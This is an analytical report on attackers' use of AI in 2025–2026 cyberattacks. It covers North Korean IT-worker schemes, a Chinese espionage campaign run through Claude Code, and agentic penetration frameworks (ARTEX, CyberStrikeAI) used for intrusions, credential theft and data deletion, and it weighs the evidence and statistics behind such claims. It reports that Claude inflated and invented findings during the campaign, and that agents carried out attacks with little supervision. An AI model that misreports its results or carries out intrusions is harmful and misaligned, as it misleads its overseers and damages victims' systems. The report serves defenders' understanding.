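London police arrested two men on 18 September on suspicion of money laundering and making articles for use in fraud, and released them on bail. Investigators found that the operators had used AI to build much of the platform.

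### Access through a job

Jasper Sleet, the North Korean IT worker programme with thousands of operators, gets its workers hired by companies, which then give them much of what an intruder would have to work to get. In April, Microsoft (2026) described how the company creates a real account for the new employee, who enters bank details for the salary and can then open internal files, email and chat. Colleagues explain how the systems work, and the worker keeps this access for as long as the job lasts.

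The worker usually needs help to hide their location. According to Microsoft's 2025 account of the scheme, the employer sends its laptop to an accomplice in the country where the worker claims to live. The accomplice keeps it online, often in a room of similar machines known as a laptop farm, and the worker controls it from North Korea, China or Russia.

After that, the worker has to do the job well enough to keep it. Microsoft reports that Jasper Sleet's workers use AI to translate messages and documents, answer technical questions and write code snippets, including in fields they don't know. AI also helps them keep a consistent tone across email, chat and documents, so that their messages are as well written as their reports.

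Most of this requires no jailbreak. The workers are using LLMs for something they "were actually designed to do", according to The Microsoft Threat Intelligence Podcast. This makes the workers hard to spot from their requests alone. Anthropic found such workers' accounts through public reports about the scheme, and found more by sharing information with other organisations.

About 80% of the workers' use of Claude on those accounts was consistent with already having a job. About 61% of the activity was front-end development, which means programming what users see on a website or in an app. Another 26% was general programming and scripting, 10% was interview preparation and 3% was work on servers and other back-end systems. Anthropic's simulated examples of their requests also include questions about office life, such as what a text smiley meant or what a colleague was saying about a picnic.

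Anthropic concluded that these workers couldn't write basic code or communicate professionally in English without AI. But Microsoft's 2025 account called the scheme's workers "highly skilled" and said some employers had counted them among their most talented staff. Both descriptions could be accurate, because ability is bound to vary in a programme this large, and the workers who depend most on AI leave the most requests for an AI company to find. Microsoft's description also covers years when workers had no such tools. Employers who see only the finished work may not be able to tell whether its quality came from the worker or the AI.

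If Anthropic is right, AI has removed a limit on the scheme's growth. North Korea used to train its IT workers for years, which limited how many it could send out. Anthropic also thinks each worker can now probably hold several jobs at once. But it gives no count of workers or jobs before and after they adopted AI, and the scheme was already large before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. Microsoft cites a US government finding that more than 300 American companies unknowingly employed such workers between 2020 and 2022.

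In January 2025, US prosecutors charged two North Koreans and three accomplices with getting workers into at least 64 American companies between 2018 and 2024. Ten of those companies paid at least $866,255. Workers who also steal from their employer can use AI to sort what they take, as other thieves can, but they also know from months in the job which files matter.

AI can write a convincing message for these workers, but it doesn't change where they connect from. In its April account, Microsoft reported a spike in "impossible travel" alerts for such new employees during their first months. These alerts appear when one account signs in from two places too far apart for someone to travel between them in the time between sign-ins. In another case, Microsoft's incident responders traced four user accounts at one company to Jasper Sleet after routine onboarding had gone wrong. The users had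 attached small devices to their work computers, which outsiders used to control the computers remotely and take sensitive data.

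## Do people still direct the attacks?

In March 2026, Microsoft said people still controlled objectives, targeting and deployment when they used AI to produce text, code or media. It also said it hadn't seen attackers use AI agents on a large scale. In October, it described attackers using agents in a campaign against hundreds of organisations.

People can control some parts of an attack and leave others to software. Someone has to set a goal, such as stealing a bank's customer records. A person or a program then has to choose the steps and carry them out.

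| Arrangement | Who sets the goal | Who chooses the steps | Who carries them out |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI as research assistant | A person | A person, with a model's advice | A person |
| Ordinary script | A person | A person, in advance | Software |
| Supervised agent | A person | The agent, with a person's approval at some points | The agent |
| Unsupervised agent | A person | The agent | The agent |
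| Fully autonomous agent | The agent | The agent | The agent |

In March, Microsoft described attackers using AI as a research assistant in breached networks. CLOSEDQUORUM, a password stealer that lets four models vote on its next action, was designed to work more like an unsupervised agent with a short list of permitted actions.

Investigators usually see only what happened on the victim's systems and have to infer who or what chose each action. The best sign of an agent is a run of sensible corrections made too quickly for a person. Speed alone is poor evidence, because ordinary scripts are fast too. But a script that meets an unexpected error stops or repeats itself, while an agent can read the error and try something else.

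### The espionage campaign of 2025

In November 2025, almost four months before Microsoft's report, Anthropic described a spying campaign that used an AI agent under human supervision. Anthropic had detected the campaign that September and attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Claude Code against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and got into a small number of them. Anthropic investigated for ten days, closing the group's accounts as it found them.

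Anthropic estimated that AI did 80% to 90% of the work and that people stepped in at perhaps four to six critical points in each intrusion. People chose the targets and decided when to move from studying a target to breaking in, whether to use stolen passwords to go further, and which data to take. Between those decisions, Claude examined systems, looked for weaknesses, tested them and sorted what it found.

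The percentage is hard to interpret because Anthropic didn't explain how it measured the work. An AI could do a very high share of the work while people kept a good deal of control. For example, if an agent performs 1,000 actions and a person gives five approvals, the agent has done more than 99% of the work by count, but the person could have ended the attack at any of the five approvals.

Outside researchers had other doubts. Anthropic published no network addresses, file fingerprints or similar traces, so other companies couldn't look for the same attackers in their own records. Dan Tentler of the security company Phobos Group told Ars Technica that he refused to believe attackers could get these models to do things that nobody else could. Anthropic also corrected its description of the attack's speed. It had first reported thousands of requests per second, and changed this to thousands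 of requests, often several per second.

Anthropic found that Claude had overstated its results and sometimes invented them, reporting passwords that didn't work or presenting public information as a secret discovery. The attackers therefore had to check its work, which limited how much they could leave to it.

The 2026 cases make Tentler's general doubt harder to maintain, because other investigators have since found attackers using agents in much the same way. Those cases don't confirm the figure of 80% to 90%, and none includes a comparable estimate.

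### Storm-3168's 18 hours

In early June 2026, an attacker spent about 18 hours in an organisation's environment on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, and deleted most of the storage accounts it targeted. Weizman and Mudi (2026) described the attack for Microsoft on 25 September in *Storm-3168*. Storm-3168 is Microsoft's name for activity it links to JADEPUFFER, a threat actor the cloud security company Sysdig had disclosed in July.

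The attacker used two hijacked accounts meant for programs instead of people, according to The Hacker News' *JADEPUFFER-Linked Attackers Used Compromised Service Principals to Delete Azure Resources* (2026). The attacker explored the environment with one account for close to 16 hours, making more than 300 requests for information. The attacker then used the other to perform over 150 operations in 35 minutes, each of which either destroyed resources or collected credentials. The destructive part lasted about seven minutes and included more than 100 attempts to delete storage accounts.

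These timings don't prove that the attacker used an agent. The exploration averaged one request every three minutes, a pace a person could easily keep up. The deletions averaged at least one every four seconds, which is too fast for someone choosing each target by hand but easy for a script with a list. The attacker also tried to delete several databases, but every attempt failed because of the same technical error. An agent that was good at correcting its mistakes would probably have worked around it.

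Sysdig's earlier case provides the stronger evidence of an agent. JADEPUFFER broke into a server, stole credentials, moved through the network, encrypted data, deleted the originals and left a ransom note demanding Bitcoin. Sysdig's researchers found that an agent had been "narrating its own intent the entire way", so they could read its reasons for each step. They called the attack the first ransomware operation that an LLM had run from beginning to end, although none of the individual techniques was new or sophisticated.

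Microsoft links the two attacks, so Sysdig's evidence makes it likely that an agent also chose and carried out the steps on Azure. The attacker's goal is less clear. Microsoft reported no ransom note and could not verify whether the attacker had taken any data, as EconoTimes noted. An extortionist makes no money by deleting files without demanding payment. Perhaps someone only wanted to cause damage, or perhaps the agent destroyed the data before anyone could use it for extortion. Nothing that has been published rules out either explanation.

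### ARTEX

Most of Microsoft's later reports on agents concern ARTEX, an open-source framework for penetration testing. In a penetration test, people a company trusts attack its systems to find weaknesses before criminals do. Intruders do much the same work, so a tool that automates it is useful to them too.

The user gives ARTEX a goal in ordinary language. Its agents break the goal into tasks and carry them out, using an outside AI model that the user selects. The FBI alert *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (13 November 2026) says this takes "minimal human interaction beyond initial objective setting". ARTEX is designed to run unsupervised, but an attacker can still watch it and intervene, and the design alone isn't enough to tell how often attackers do.

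A developer called Autumn-27 released ARTEX on GitHub in July 2026, and attackers were using it by August. *Microsoft blames ConnectWise attacks on Chinese state hacker using ARTEX AI agents* (Greig, 2026) identifies the developer as Li Puhua, a Chinese cybersecurity engineer. On 8 October, Li announced that the project would become closed source because of the misuse. Li said the tool was for companies to test their own systems and denied responsibility for crimes committed with it.

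By then, other developers had copied the code. Greig (2026) adds in *Microsoft*, a later news report for The Record, that at least one Chinese company sells access to a version of it. The FBI cited researchers who had found more than 1,600 ARTEX control panels exposed on the internet by early November. ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026) reports that a longer count, from 1 June to 24 November, found 8,427. About 90% of those first appeared after Li withdrew the code. Many belong to researchers and legitimate testers, so these figures measure how far the tool has spread, not how many attackers use it.

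The FBI found that attackers mostly ran ARTEX with Chinese models, especially DeepSeek's Flash family. These were cheap and capable enough, and the FBI saw little sign of safeguards against this kind of use. The choice of model also affects what investigators can learn. Anthropic could describe the human decisions in the 2025 campaign because the attackers used Claude, which left the company with a record of their requests. Nobody has published such a record for an attack with ARTEX, so outsiders know less about the part people played in these newer attacks, even though there are far more of them.

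### Storm-0940 and ConnectWise

Microsoft's most detailed case involves Storm-0940, a group aligned with the Chinese state and active since 2021. Microsoft published *AI-driven, large-scale nation-state campaign using ARTEX enables supply chain compromise* (2026) on 21 October. Kapko (2026) reports in *Microsoft pins ConnectWise supply-chain attack to China-state aligned threat group* that Storm-0940 had been using ARTEX since as early as September to automate attacks on hundreds of organisations around the world, including aerospace and defence companies, law firms, media organisations and think tanks.

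Most of the attempts failed, but in several cases the group gained privileged access less than three hours after first targeting an organisation. Microsoft said the group had secured lasting privileged access at "many organizations".

As part of the campaign, the group tried unsuccessfully to guess the passwords of 327 accounts at eight organisations. It made more than 151,000 failed sign-in attempts in the four days ending on 14 October, averaging about 26 a minute and peaking at 2,900. According to Greig, nearly 98% of the activity got a response that the account was locked. Most of this effort was wasted, because a locked account normally rejects even the correct password. A careful human operator would probably have stopped much earlier. Password guessing at this speed also doesn't need AI, since simple programs have done it for decades.

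The next day, Storm-0940 targeted ConnectWise, which sells software for managing other companies' IT. ConnectWise's Cloud Backup service holds copies of customers' Microsoft 365 data and therefore has wide access to their accounts. The group could use stolen credentials for the service to sign in to customers' environments through an application those customers already trusted.

Here the agents did much more than guess passwords. Microsoft wrote that after some customers' environments were compromised, agents acting "on behalf of the threat actor" explored the organisation's directory, altered credentials to keep access, and made changes involving user groups and privileged roles. ConnectWise temporarily shut down services on Saturday 17 October and began restoring them in phases the following Wednesday.

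It is unclear how much damage the attack did. Microsoft said the group had used ARTEX to "reach" more than 2,250 tenants (a tenant is one organisation's separate area in a cloud service). It didn't say how many the group had compromised, and noted that a successful sign-in doesn't necessarily mean that anyone stole data. The FBI's alert says the attack "enabled access" to more than 2,250 tenants, but the copy in Hays Post's *FBI warning* (2026) refers to "attempted sign-ins". That wording fits Microsoft's account better, so 2,250 is probably the number of organisations the group tried to access.

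Microsoft also reports 2,900 sign-in attempts a minute in the ConnectWise attack. At that rate, the group could have tried all 2,250 tenants once in about 47 seconds.

There is little direct evidence of what the group's human members did. The targets resemble those a state intelligence service would want, which suggests that people chose the organisations or at least the industries. In its published account, Microsoft does not identify who decided to give up on passwords and go after a supplier instead, a change that gave the group a way into many companies at once. A person could have made that decision after reading the week's results, or the stolen credentials could have come from a separate operation.

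### Six groups in one autumn

Microsoft soon reported on other attackers besides Storm-0940. On 5 November, its *Threat actors use agentic AI tooling to find and abuse exposed secrets* (2026) described attackers who had used the ARTEX framework to search public code on GitHub for credentials that programmers had left there by mistake. Agents then used those credentials to act inside the organisations they belonged to. On 6 November, Microsoft reported that Storm-3358 had also used ARTEX, against financial firms in October.

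Microsoft's *What defenders need to know about ARTEX* (2026), published on 25 November, names six groups that have used the framework:

| Group | What Microsoft or the press has reported |
|---|---|
| Storm-0940 | Aligned with the Chinese state; hundreds of organisations targeted since September |
| Storm-3358 | Financially motivated; financial firms targeted since October |
| Onyx Sleet and Pearl Sleet | North Korean; seen with ARTEX since late October |
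| Crystal Typhoon and Salt Typhoon | Chinese state-backed; ARTEX now among their regular tools |

Microsoft hasn't said how many victims the last four groups attacked with ARTEX, or how long those attacks lasted. It says only that the six groups used ARTEX to speed up "existing workflows" for exploring networks, attacking credentials and breaking into web applications. Salt Typhoon, the best known of the six, was already dangerous without ARTEX, since US agencies blame it for breaching at least nine telecommunications companies in 2024.

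Attackers whom Microsoft doesn't name have also used the framework. The FBI describes attacks on South Korean financial institutions in which criminals stole personal information about some 67,000 people. Greig writes that The New York Times and Nextgov reported in late November that attackers had allegedly used ARTEX against the CIA and two other US intelligence bodies.

The FBI says ARTEX lets people with minimal technical expertise run complex attacks on many targets at once. That may be right, but the groups Microsoft names are weak evidence for it, because at least five of the six work for or with a state and several have years of experience. Better evidence would be a case where investigators identified a beginner who had used ARTEX to get into a well-defended network.

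### CyberStrikeAI at an internet provider

On 1 December, *Threat actors use AI-assisted framework to target Linux systems* (Maniath and Jasmin, 2026) described attacks involving another framework, CyberStrikeAI, which also began as an open-source tool for authorised testing. The security company ThreatBook had acquired it in late September and withdrew it about two months later because attackers were abusing it.

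The main victim was an internet service provider that Microsoft doesn't name. According to The Hacker News' *Microsoft Details AI-Assisted ISP Attack That Compromised Three Peer Servers* (2026), the intruder was querying subscribers' names, addresses and telephone numbers about seven minutes after the first command investigators recovered. Within 13 minutes, the intruder had planted tools for continued access on three more servers. Geller (2026) reports in *Attackers use AI to target Linux systems at key firms* that defenders contained the intrusion after a few hours. These timings leave out any preparation before the first recovered command, so the whole attack may have taken much longer.

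This case looks more like the work of an agent than the Azure attack does. The intruder repeatedly ran into obstacles and switched accounts, tools or routes. When one way out of the network failed, the intruder built another within minutes. Several kinds of work also went on at the same time, which would be difficult for a single person. The provider's application was custom-made, so a script written for a common product would not have been enough.

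Microsoft linked the attack to CyberStrikeAI because the compromised machines had communicated with a server that also hosted the tool's control panel. It said this "doesn't show how each action was performed" or how the operator and the AI had divided the work. Some press coverage goes further. Decipher's *The Age of AI Framework Intrusions is Here* (2026) says that the operation "autonomously" set up its new route, then allows that a human may have been guiding it. The first claim is plausible but goes beyond Microsoft's evidence, because a small team with good tools could also have worked on several things at once.

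Microsoft saw similar behaviour in seven other intrusions, which Geller describes as likely AI-enabled. ThreatRoundup's *AI-Assisted Intruders Hit an ISP’s Subscriber Data in Seven Minutes* (2026) lists a government body, a national rail operator, a retailer and two universities among the victims. Behaviour matters even more as evidence in those cases, so a mistake about what counts as a sign of AI could affect the assessment of several of them.

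In the month before Microsoft's post, the attacker who breached the provider replaced CyberStrikeAI with a modified version of ARTEX, renamed Hounded, so this attacker could evidently use one framework in place of another. The wording for AI's role in Microsoft's titles varies with the evidence, perhaps deliberately. Microsoft called the Storm-3168 attacks "agentic-driven", the Storm-0940 campaign "AI-driven" and the CyberStrikeAI intrusions only "AI-assisted".

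### The ranking of North Korean groups

Microsoft's October study of North Korea ranks eight of the country's groups on a four-stage scale of AI adoption, according to IntelFusions.

| Stage | Groups |
|---|---|
| Emerging | None |
| Expanding | Emerald Sleet |
| Accelerating | Diamond Sleet, Onyx Sleet, Pearl Sleet, Sapphire Sleet |
| Operationalized | Jade Sleet, Coral Sleet, Jasper Sleet |

A group reaches the top stage when AI is part of its whole workflow. In June, for example, Jade Sleet posed as recruiters from three invented companies. Microsoft took the campaign's speed and breadth as a sign that the group was using generative AI to learn about its targets and contact more of them. Onyx Sleet, one stage lower, made more than 100 phishing documents in August and September. The files showed that it had produced dozens at a time within minutes, very probably on an AI platform.

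Microsoft concluded that North Korean operations remain human-directed and are not fully autonomous. A higher stage on the scale doesn't mean that a group has handed over more control, because a group can use AI everywhere and still choose every step itself. Onyx Sleet and Pearl Sleet, the two groups that Microsoft has seen using ARTEX, are on the third stage. Jasper Sleet is at the top, although its IT workers are at the keyboard themselves all day.

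The verdict also rests on little evidence about agents. Microsoft published it on 29 October and had seen the two groups with ARTEX only since late October, so it had at most a couple of weeks of activity to judge. The verdict also covers only North Korea, and much of that country's hacking depends on gaining someone's trust through a false identity, which a tool for testing networks doesn't do.

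### Old techniques at a new speed

Microsoft said on 25 November that the ARTEX framework "does not introduce new attack techniques". But it also said that ARTEX can get from first exploring a target to lasting, privileged access "in a matter of minutes".

Both can be true, because technique is only part of what makes an intrusion slow. A human intruder has to read each result, interpret it, decide what to do and then do it. Humans also sleep and work on one problem at a time. In the hypothetical 40-hour intrusion described earlier, the human's share of the work limited the attacker to 2.5 times the old speed. An agent that also carries out the steps removes that limit. If it cut all 40 hours by nine tenths, the intrusion would take four hours, and the security team that needed 30 hours to respond would be 26 hours late.

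Microsoft, however, was using "minutes" to describe what ARTEX can do. For Storm-0940's real attacks, it reported less than three hours in several cases, in a campaign where most attempts failed. The times are also measured from different points. Storm-0940's three hours are counted from when the group first targeted an organisation, and the seven minutes at the internet provider are counted from the first recovered command on a server the intruder could already use. Nobody has published a typical time for attacks with ARTEX that includes the slow and unsuccessful ones.

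Greater scale can matter even when attackers use only familiar techniques. Microsoft noted that agents work through nights, weekends and holidays, and can try several ways into an organisation at once. A team of ten skilled intruders might once have attacked a handful of companies in a month. With agents, it can try to break into hundreds, and it needs to succeed at only a small fraction of them.

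### Which March claims have been overtaken?

The judgement that agents were not in use at scale is plainly out of date. It was reasonable in March, when the main public case was one campaign against about 30 organisations. By the end of November, Microsoft had named six groups using a single framework, one of which had attacked hundreds of organisations. The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks* (2026), a notice of 5 December, describes ARTEX as one example of a broader shift to "largely automated cyberattacks". ("Super intelligence" is the notice's term for AI tools of this kind.)

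Microsoft's explanation in March has held up better than the judgement itself. It thought unreliability was one of the main things holding attackers back, and agents still fail often. Storm-0940's agents kept trying accounts that were already locked, and every attempt to delete a database on Azure failed. But Microsoft underestimated how little this would matter to attackers who could tolerate failure. An unreliable agent is a poor choice for a delicate operation against one ministry, but it's much more attractive to a group that has hundreds of targets and a cheap model and doesn't mind setting off alarms.

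Microsoft's March statement that AI wasn't automating lateral movement is also out of date. Sysdig has since described an agent that moved through a victim's network on its own. There was already an exception when Microsoft wrote, because in the 2025 campaign Claude used stolen passwords to move through networks after people approved their use.

Microsoft made its claim about human control with text, code and media in mind, and nothing has contradicted it for those uses. In attacks more generally, people still set the goals but now have much less control over the individual steps. There is no evidence in any of the 2026 cases that an agent set its own goal. ThreatRoundup, summarising press coverage of the FBI's December notice, says that people still pick the targets and supervise the runs. But while people apparently choose the organisation, agents can now choose which of its machines and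 accounts to attack.

Human supervision has also weakened. The 2025 campaign paused at several points until the people behind it gave their approval. ARTEX can go from exploring a target to stealing its data without pausing. Its operator can stop the run, but at the speeds Microsoft describes, much of the damage may be done before the operator has read the first results. In that case, most of the operator's control lies in the original instruction.

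Microsoft's claim that AI speeds up existing practice without "introducing fundamentally new behaviors" still holds, and its own account of ARTEX supports it. Its main finding, that most malicious use of AI is to produce text, code and media, probably still holds too. The October study shows that North Korean groups still use AI mainly this way, and a group can use a chatbot every day but an agent only occasionally. However, neither Microsoft nor the FBI has published counts that would allow a comparison of the two kinds of use.

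## How strong is Microsoft's evidence?

Microsoft's March report rarely explains how the company knows that an attacker used AI. The attacker's finished work rarely shows whether AI was involved. A phishing email in fluent English may come from a chatbot or from someone who writes English well, and a repaired script looks much the same whether a person or an AI found the error.

### How can anyone tell?

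Most of Microsoft's telemetry shows the victim's side of an attack. In its *Digital Defense Report 2025*, Microsoft (2025) reported a daily average of five billion screened emails and 38 million signs of risk to people's accounts. These records can show which message arrived, who clicked on it and what happened next, but not which tools the sender used to write it. They show the use of AI directly only in special cases, such as when malware contacts an AI model from the victim's machine.

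Trends in telemetry are even weaker evidence. In the same annual report, Microsoft suggested that a 32% rise in attacks on accounts in the first half of 2025 might reflect attackers' use of AI to write convincing lures. But it also reported that password guessing made up more than 97% of such attacks between April and June. Guessing a password doesn't require a lure, so better lures probably explain very little of the rise.

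Emoji and chatty comments in recovered files are weak evidence that attackers used AI, while saved instructions like those behind VoidLink are much stronger.

AI providers' account records also show what users requested, but not whether they ran the code or sent the email. Someone still has to connect the account to a known group, as Microsoft and OpenAI did in 2024.

Microsoft is an AI provider. In July 2024, it uncovered a network, which it calls Storm-2139, that used stolen API keys to get around the safeguards of several AI services, including Microsoft's own. It traced the people who built and sold the tools for doing this and sued them. Their customers were making abusive images, not breaking into companies, but the case shows that Microsoft can investigate misuse of its own models in detail.

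In its February 2024 account, Microsoft also promised to tell the public, "as appropriate", about the nature and extent of attackers' AI use within its systems. The March 2026 report would have been a natural place to do so, but Microsoft didn't say whether any of the attackers it described had used the company's own models.

Speed is the least direct clue that intruders are using AI. In SecureWorld's *AI Is Now a Full-Lifecycle Weapon* (2026), Vincenzo Iozzo, who runs the identity security company SlashID, said that intruders were moving from their first foothold to other machines ever faster, "in large part because of AI-assisted offensive operations". That may be true, but stolen passwords and ready-made scripts also save intruders time. To show that AI caused the increase in speed, Iozzo would need to compare similar intrusions with and without it.

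### Grading the March claims

The evidence that Microsoft published in March is much better for some claims than for others.

| Claim | What Microsoft showed | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Jasper Sleet uses AI to invent applicants and keep jobs | A named group, a named face-swapping app and two CVs with the same portrait | Strong; Anthropic's account records agree |
| Coral Sleet writes malware with AI | A named group and snippets of its code | Good on use, weak on how much AI helped |
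| Coral Sleet has an agentic workflow | A named group, but no sample and no account of how Microsoft observed it | Moderate |
| Emerald Sleet studies software flaws with AI | A named group and flaw, with OpenAI's help | Strong but old |
| Attackers use GANs to create look-alike domains | No group, campaign or domain | Weak |
| Intruders use AI at seven stages after a break-in | No group, victim or case | Weak alone; other companies' cases support much of it |
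| Malware that queries a model is experimental | Other organisations' public reports | Moderate, and open to checking |
| Most malicious use produces text, code or media | No counts | Plausible, but outsiders can't check it |

The Emerald Sleet case repeats Microsoft's 2024 research with OpenAI, including the same Windows flaw, CVE-2022-30190, so it can't help show that attackers' use of AI has grown since 2024. Microsoft gave no date for the case in its March 2026 findings, and a reader could easily mistake it for a recent observation.

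Microsoft had also made the claim about GANs five months earlier, in its 2025 annual report. That report had a very similar passage, with the same explanation of how a generator and a discriminator produce convincing names. It went further, claiming that AI could create thousands of look-alike domains within minutes. Neither publication identified a real campaign.

The post-compromise list is the longest part of the report and the hardest to assess. Microsoft writes that AI "assists" with one task and "helps" with another, which could describe what its analysts saw attackers do or what they know a model can do. The section's opening implies the former. Anthropic's cases make much of the list believable, but a reader with only Microsoft's report would have to take all of it on trust.

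The exact wording of some example prompts also seems to be Microsoft's illustration. Microsoft says it observed attackers telling models to play a trusted role, but then gives examples of what they "could" ask. It also says Jasper Sleet asked for lists of names and email formats, but introduces the examples with "might".

The March 2026 report doesn't give the share of attacks that involve AI or the time that AI saves attackers. Both numbers would have made it much more useful. Microsoft has published such shares for other techniques. In its 2025 annual report, it found that 47% of the break-ins its Defender Experts team had notified customers about began with ClickFix, a trick that gets victims to paste a malicious command into their own computers.

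Investigators can see a pasted command but may find no trace of a chatbot, so AI use is harder to count. Microsoft could still have counted, for example, how many of the OtterCookie samples it examined had signs of AI authorship. That would have shown whether its published snippets were typical.

### Where the 54% figure comes from

In its follow-up from the RSAC conference, Microsoft wrote that when attackers build AI into phishing, "we are seeing click-through rates reach 54%", compared with roughly 12% for more traditional campaigns. The wording suggests that Microsoft had measured this in real attacks. It cited no source, but the figures match those in its 2025 annual report, where a reference on the same page leads to an academic experiment.

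Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, sent test emails to 101 people. They recruited participants around universities with flyers and emails, offering a $5 gift card or donation. Participants gave their university and field of work, and expected to receive targeted marketing emails. The researchers randomly divided them into four groups of about 25.

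| Email | Who or what wrote it | Clicked the link |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Adapted from ordinary spam | 12% |
| Human expert | A person, with one email for the whole group | 54% |
| Automated AI | A model, after searching for information about each recipient | 54% |
| AI with human review | The same system, with a person able to correct it | 56% |

The human expert did exactly as well as the AI, so the gap between 54% and 12% mostly measures the difference between a carefully targeted message and generic spam, not what AI adds to a phishing email. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) notes that earlier research had already found personalised phishing generally more effective than untargeted phishing. Its own study of how people judge such emails therefore used a fairer comparison, between targeted emails written by AI and targeted emails from real attacks.

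The groups were also small. With about 25 people in each, 12% means three people and 54% means 13 or 14. A gap this wide is unlikely to be due to chance, but the "4.5 times" figure is very imprecise. A standard calculation puts the true ratio between the two rates at about 1.5 to 14.

The experiment differed from a real campaign in other ways. The researchers adjusted the control email until it passed the spam filters of every email program they tested, whereas filters stop many real phishing messages. The AI system also started with each participant's university and field, which a real attacker would have to find out. On the other hand, only 60 of the 101 participants showed any sign of activity, so the rates among people who actually read the emails may have been higher. The models are also long out of date, and current ones may write better lures.

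The experiment better supports a different claim, that AI makes targeted phishing cheap. When the researchers worked by hand on four targets, finding information and writing an email took about 34 minutes per target. The automated system needed no human time and cost roughly four cents an email. At those rates, 1,000 targets would take a person about 14 weeks of full-time work, while the AI system would cost about $40.

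That comparison slightly favors the AI, because the human expert needed only one email for the whole group. However, the researchers doubted that a single email would work on a larger and more varied audience, where the savings would matter. They also estimated that AI could make phishing up to 50 times as profitable.

Retellings gradually dropped these conditions. The researchers correctly described the AI emails as 350% better than the control. The 2025 annual report called the difference "a 4.5x increase", and SC Media's *Higher phishing success, profitability seen with AI emails* reported that AI-generated phishing was 4.5 times more likely to fool people. A Microsoft marketing sheet then put the 54% beside a count, from the company's own monitoring, of 15.9 billion attempts to create accounts. The RSAC follow-up later described the same gap as "a 450% increase in effectiveness" that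 Microsoft was "seeing". None of these retellings mentions that the human expert had done equally well.

### Commercial interest and wide visibility

Microsoft sells many of the products that it recommends in the March report, including Defender, Purview and Security Copilot. The report also promotes a new Security Dashboard for AI. A frightening account of AI attacks helps to sell such products. The 2025 annual report lists a team that chooses metrics for public use and "ensures that the messages align with Microsoft's perspectives". Most large companies probably have people who do this, but the team's role is a good reason to trace figures like the 54% to their source.

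Yet the March report is much more cautious about lateral movement, malware and agents than Microsoft's annual report was five months earlier. In the introduction to the annual report, Microsoft wrote that attackers were using AI to automate lateral movement, and that autonomous malware and agents were "now capable of adapting their tactics on the fly", though on a later page it treated autonomous malware as a threat for the coming year. A company that only wanted to alarm its customers would be unlikely to tone down its claims.

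Microsoft also sells AI models and coding tools, so it has an opposing interest in describing their misuse mildly and stressing that people remain in charge.

The report is worth reading despite these interests because Microsoft has a wide view of attackers' activity. Microsoft says it has disrupted thousands of accounts connected with fraudulent IT workers. With that many accounts to compare, it can see the same portrait under several names, where a single employer might notice only one suspicious applicant. Microsoft can also compare a group's new behaviour with years of the group's earlier work, so its judgements about Coral Sleet deserve more weight than an outsider's guess from a code sample.

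This view is much less useful for estimating how common AI use is. Even trillions of security signals a day aren't enough for that if most would look the same whether or not the attacker had used a chatbot.

### What other organisations concluded

Google's assessments are the closest to Microsoft's in scope. In November 2025, Google Threat Intelligence Group described a new phase in which attackers no longer used AI "just for productivity gains" but also deployed new AI-enabled malware in real operations. Microsoft's description four months later, "experimental and uneven", understates the significance of the two programs that had reached real targets, but it better reflects how rare such malware was.

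By February 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group's emphasis was closer to Microsoft's. It reported that attackers had made productivity gains in reconnaissance, social engineering and malware development during the last quarter of 2025. In May, it described AI use on an "industrial scale", a stronger phrase than anything in Microsoft's March report. Google says it draws on investigations by its incident response company Mandiant, its AI model Gemini and its own research. It can therefore observe both attackers' requests to a model and the damage in victims' networks, though, like Microsoft, it has security products to sell.

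OpenAI gave a more reserved assessment in October 2025, reporting that attackers were adding AI to their old methods to work faster and that its models had not given them new offensive abilities. Microsoft's position is almost exactly the same, but both companies sell AI and have a reason to prefer the milder reading.

Anthropic went further than any of them in 2025, even though it sells AI too. In August, it concluded that criminals were using models to carry out attacks, not only to get advice, and in November it described the Chinese spying campaign. Microsoft said in March that it had not observed attackers using agents on a large scale. This is consistent with Anthropic's findings, since a few serious cases are not large-scale use.

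The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), a government body with no products to sell, judged in May 2025 that AI would almost certainly make parts of cyber intrusions more effective and efficient up to 2027. It thought fully automated advanced attacks were unlikely before then and expected skilled people to remain involved. JADEPUFFER's ransomware attack in 2026 came close to contradicting that forecast, although Sysdig didn't consider the attack's techniques sophisticated. Outsiders can't fully check the NCSC's reasoning, because its assessments may rest partly on secret intelligence.

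All five organisations agree that AI makes existing kinds of attack faster or easier. They differ mainly on how much of an attack AI can carry out, probably in part because they see different evidence. Anthropic runs a coding agent and can watch criminals misuse it. Microsoft mostly sees emails, accounts and computers, where AI's part in an attack is harder to detect.

### The sceptics

Security researchers have been among the sharpest critics of claims about AI attacks. Dan Tentler questioned whether attackers could get as much out of a model as Anthropic's spying case suggested. Others have objected to bad statistics. A 2025 working paper from MIT's business school and the company Safe Security reported that about 80% of ransomware attacks used AI, based on some 2,800 incidents. The security researcher Kevin Beaumont called the paper ridiculous and complained that it gave no evidence for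 describing almost every major ransomware group as using AI. Marcus Hutchins mocked its method. MIT removed the paper from its website that November.

Hutchins accepts that attackers use AI, and in later work for Expel he documented HexagonalRodent's heavy use of it. He objected to a number that nobody had properly measured. Microsoft's March report avoids that mistake by giving no percentage, which is frustrating but better than giving an unsupported one. However, the same objection applies to how Microsoft used the 54% figure.

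### "At every stage"

On 7 March 2026, the day after Microsoft published its report, the news site BleepingComputer ran the headline "Microsoft: Hackers abusing AI at every stage of cyberattacks". Lawrence Abrams (2026) opened the article more carefully, writing that attackers increasingly used AI to speed up their work and lower technical barriers.

The headline is defensible if it means that, for each stage, at least one attacker has used AI, but it misleads readers if they conclude that a typical attack uses AI from beginning to end. Suppose investigators study 70 attacks, each with seven stages. Ten attacks use AI only at the first stage, ten only at the second, and so on. The investigators could truthfully report AI "at every stage", although each attack used no AI at six of its seven stages.

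Microsoft encouraged the broader reading. Its March report included a diagram of AI use across the attack lifecycle, and its RSAC follow-up said that AI "appears across the entire lifecycle". Microsoft did caution in March that its examples didn't cover every technique or every threat actor that uses AI.

SecureWorld's headline, "AI Is Now a Full-Lifecycle Weapon", is harder to defend, because Microsoft mostly described AI as an accelerator. The article is better than its headline because it includes Microsoft's statements that people control targeting and that large-scale use of agents had not appeared.

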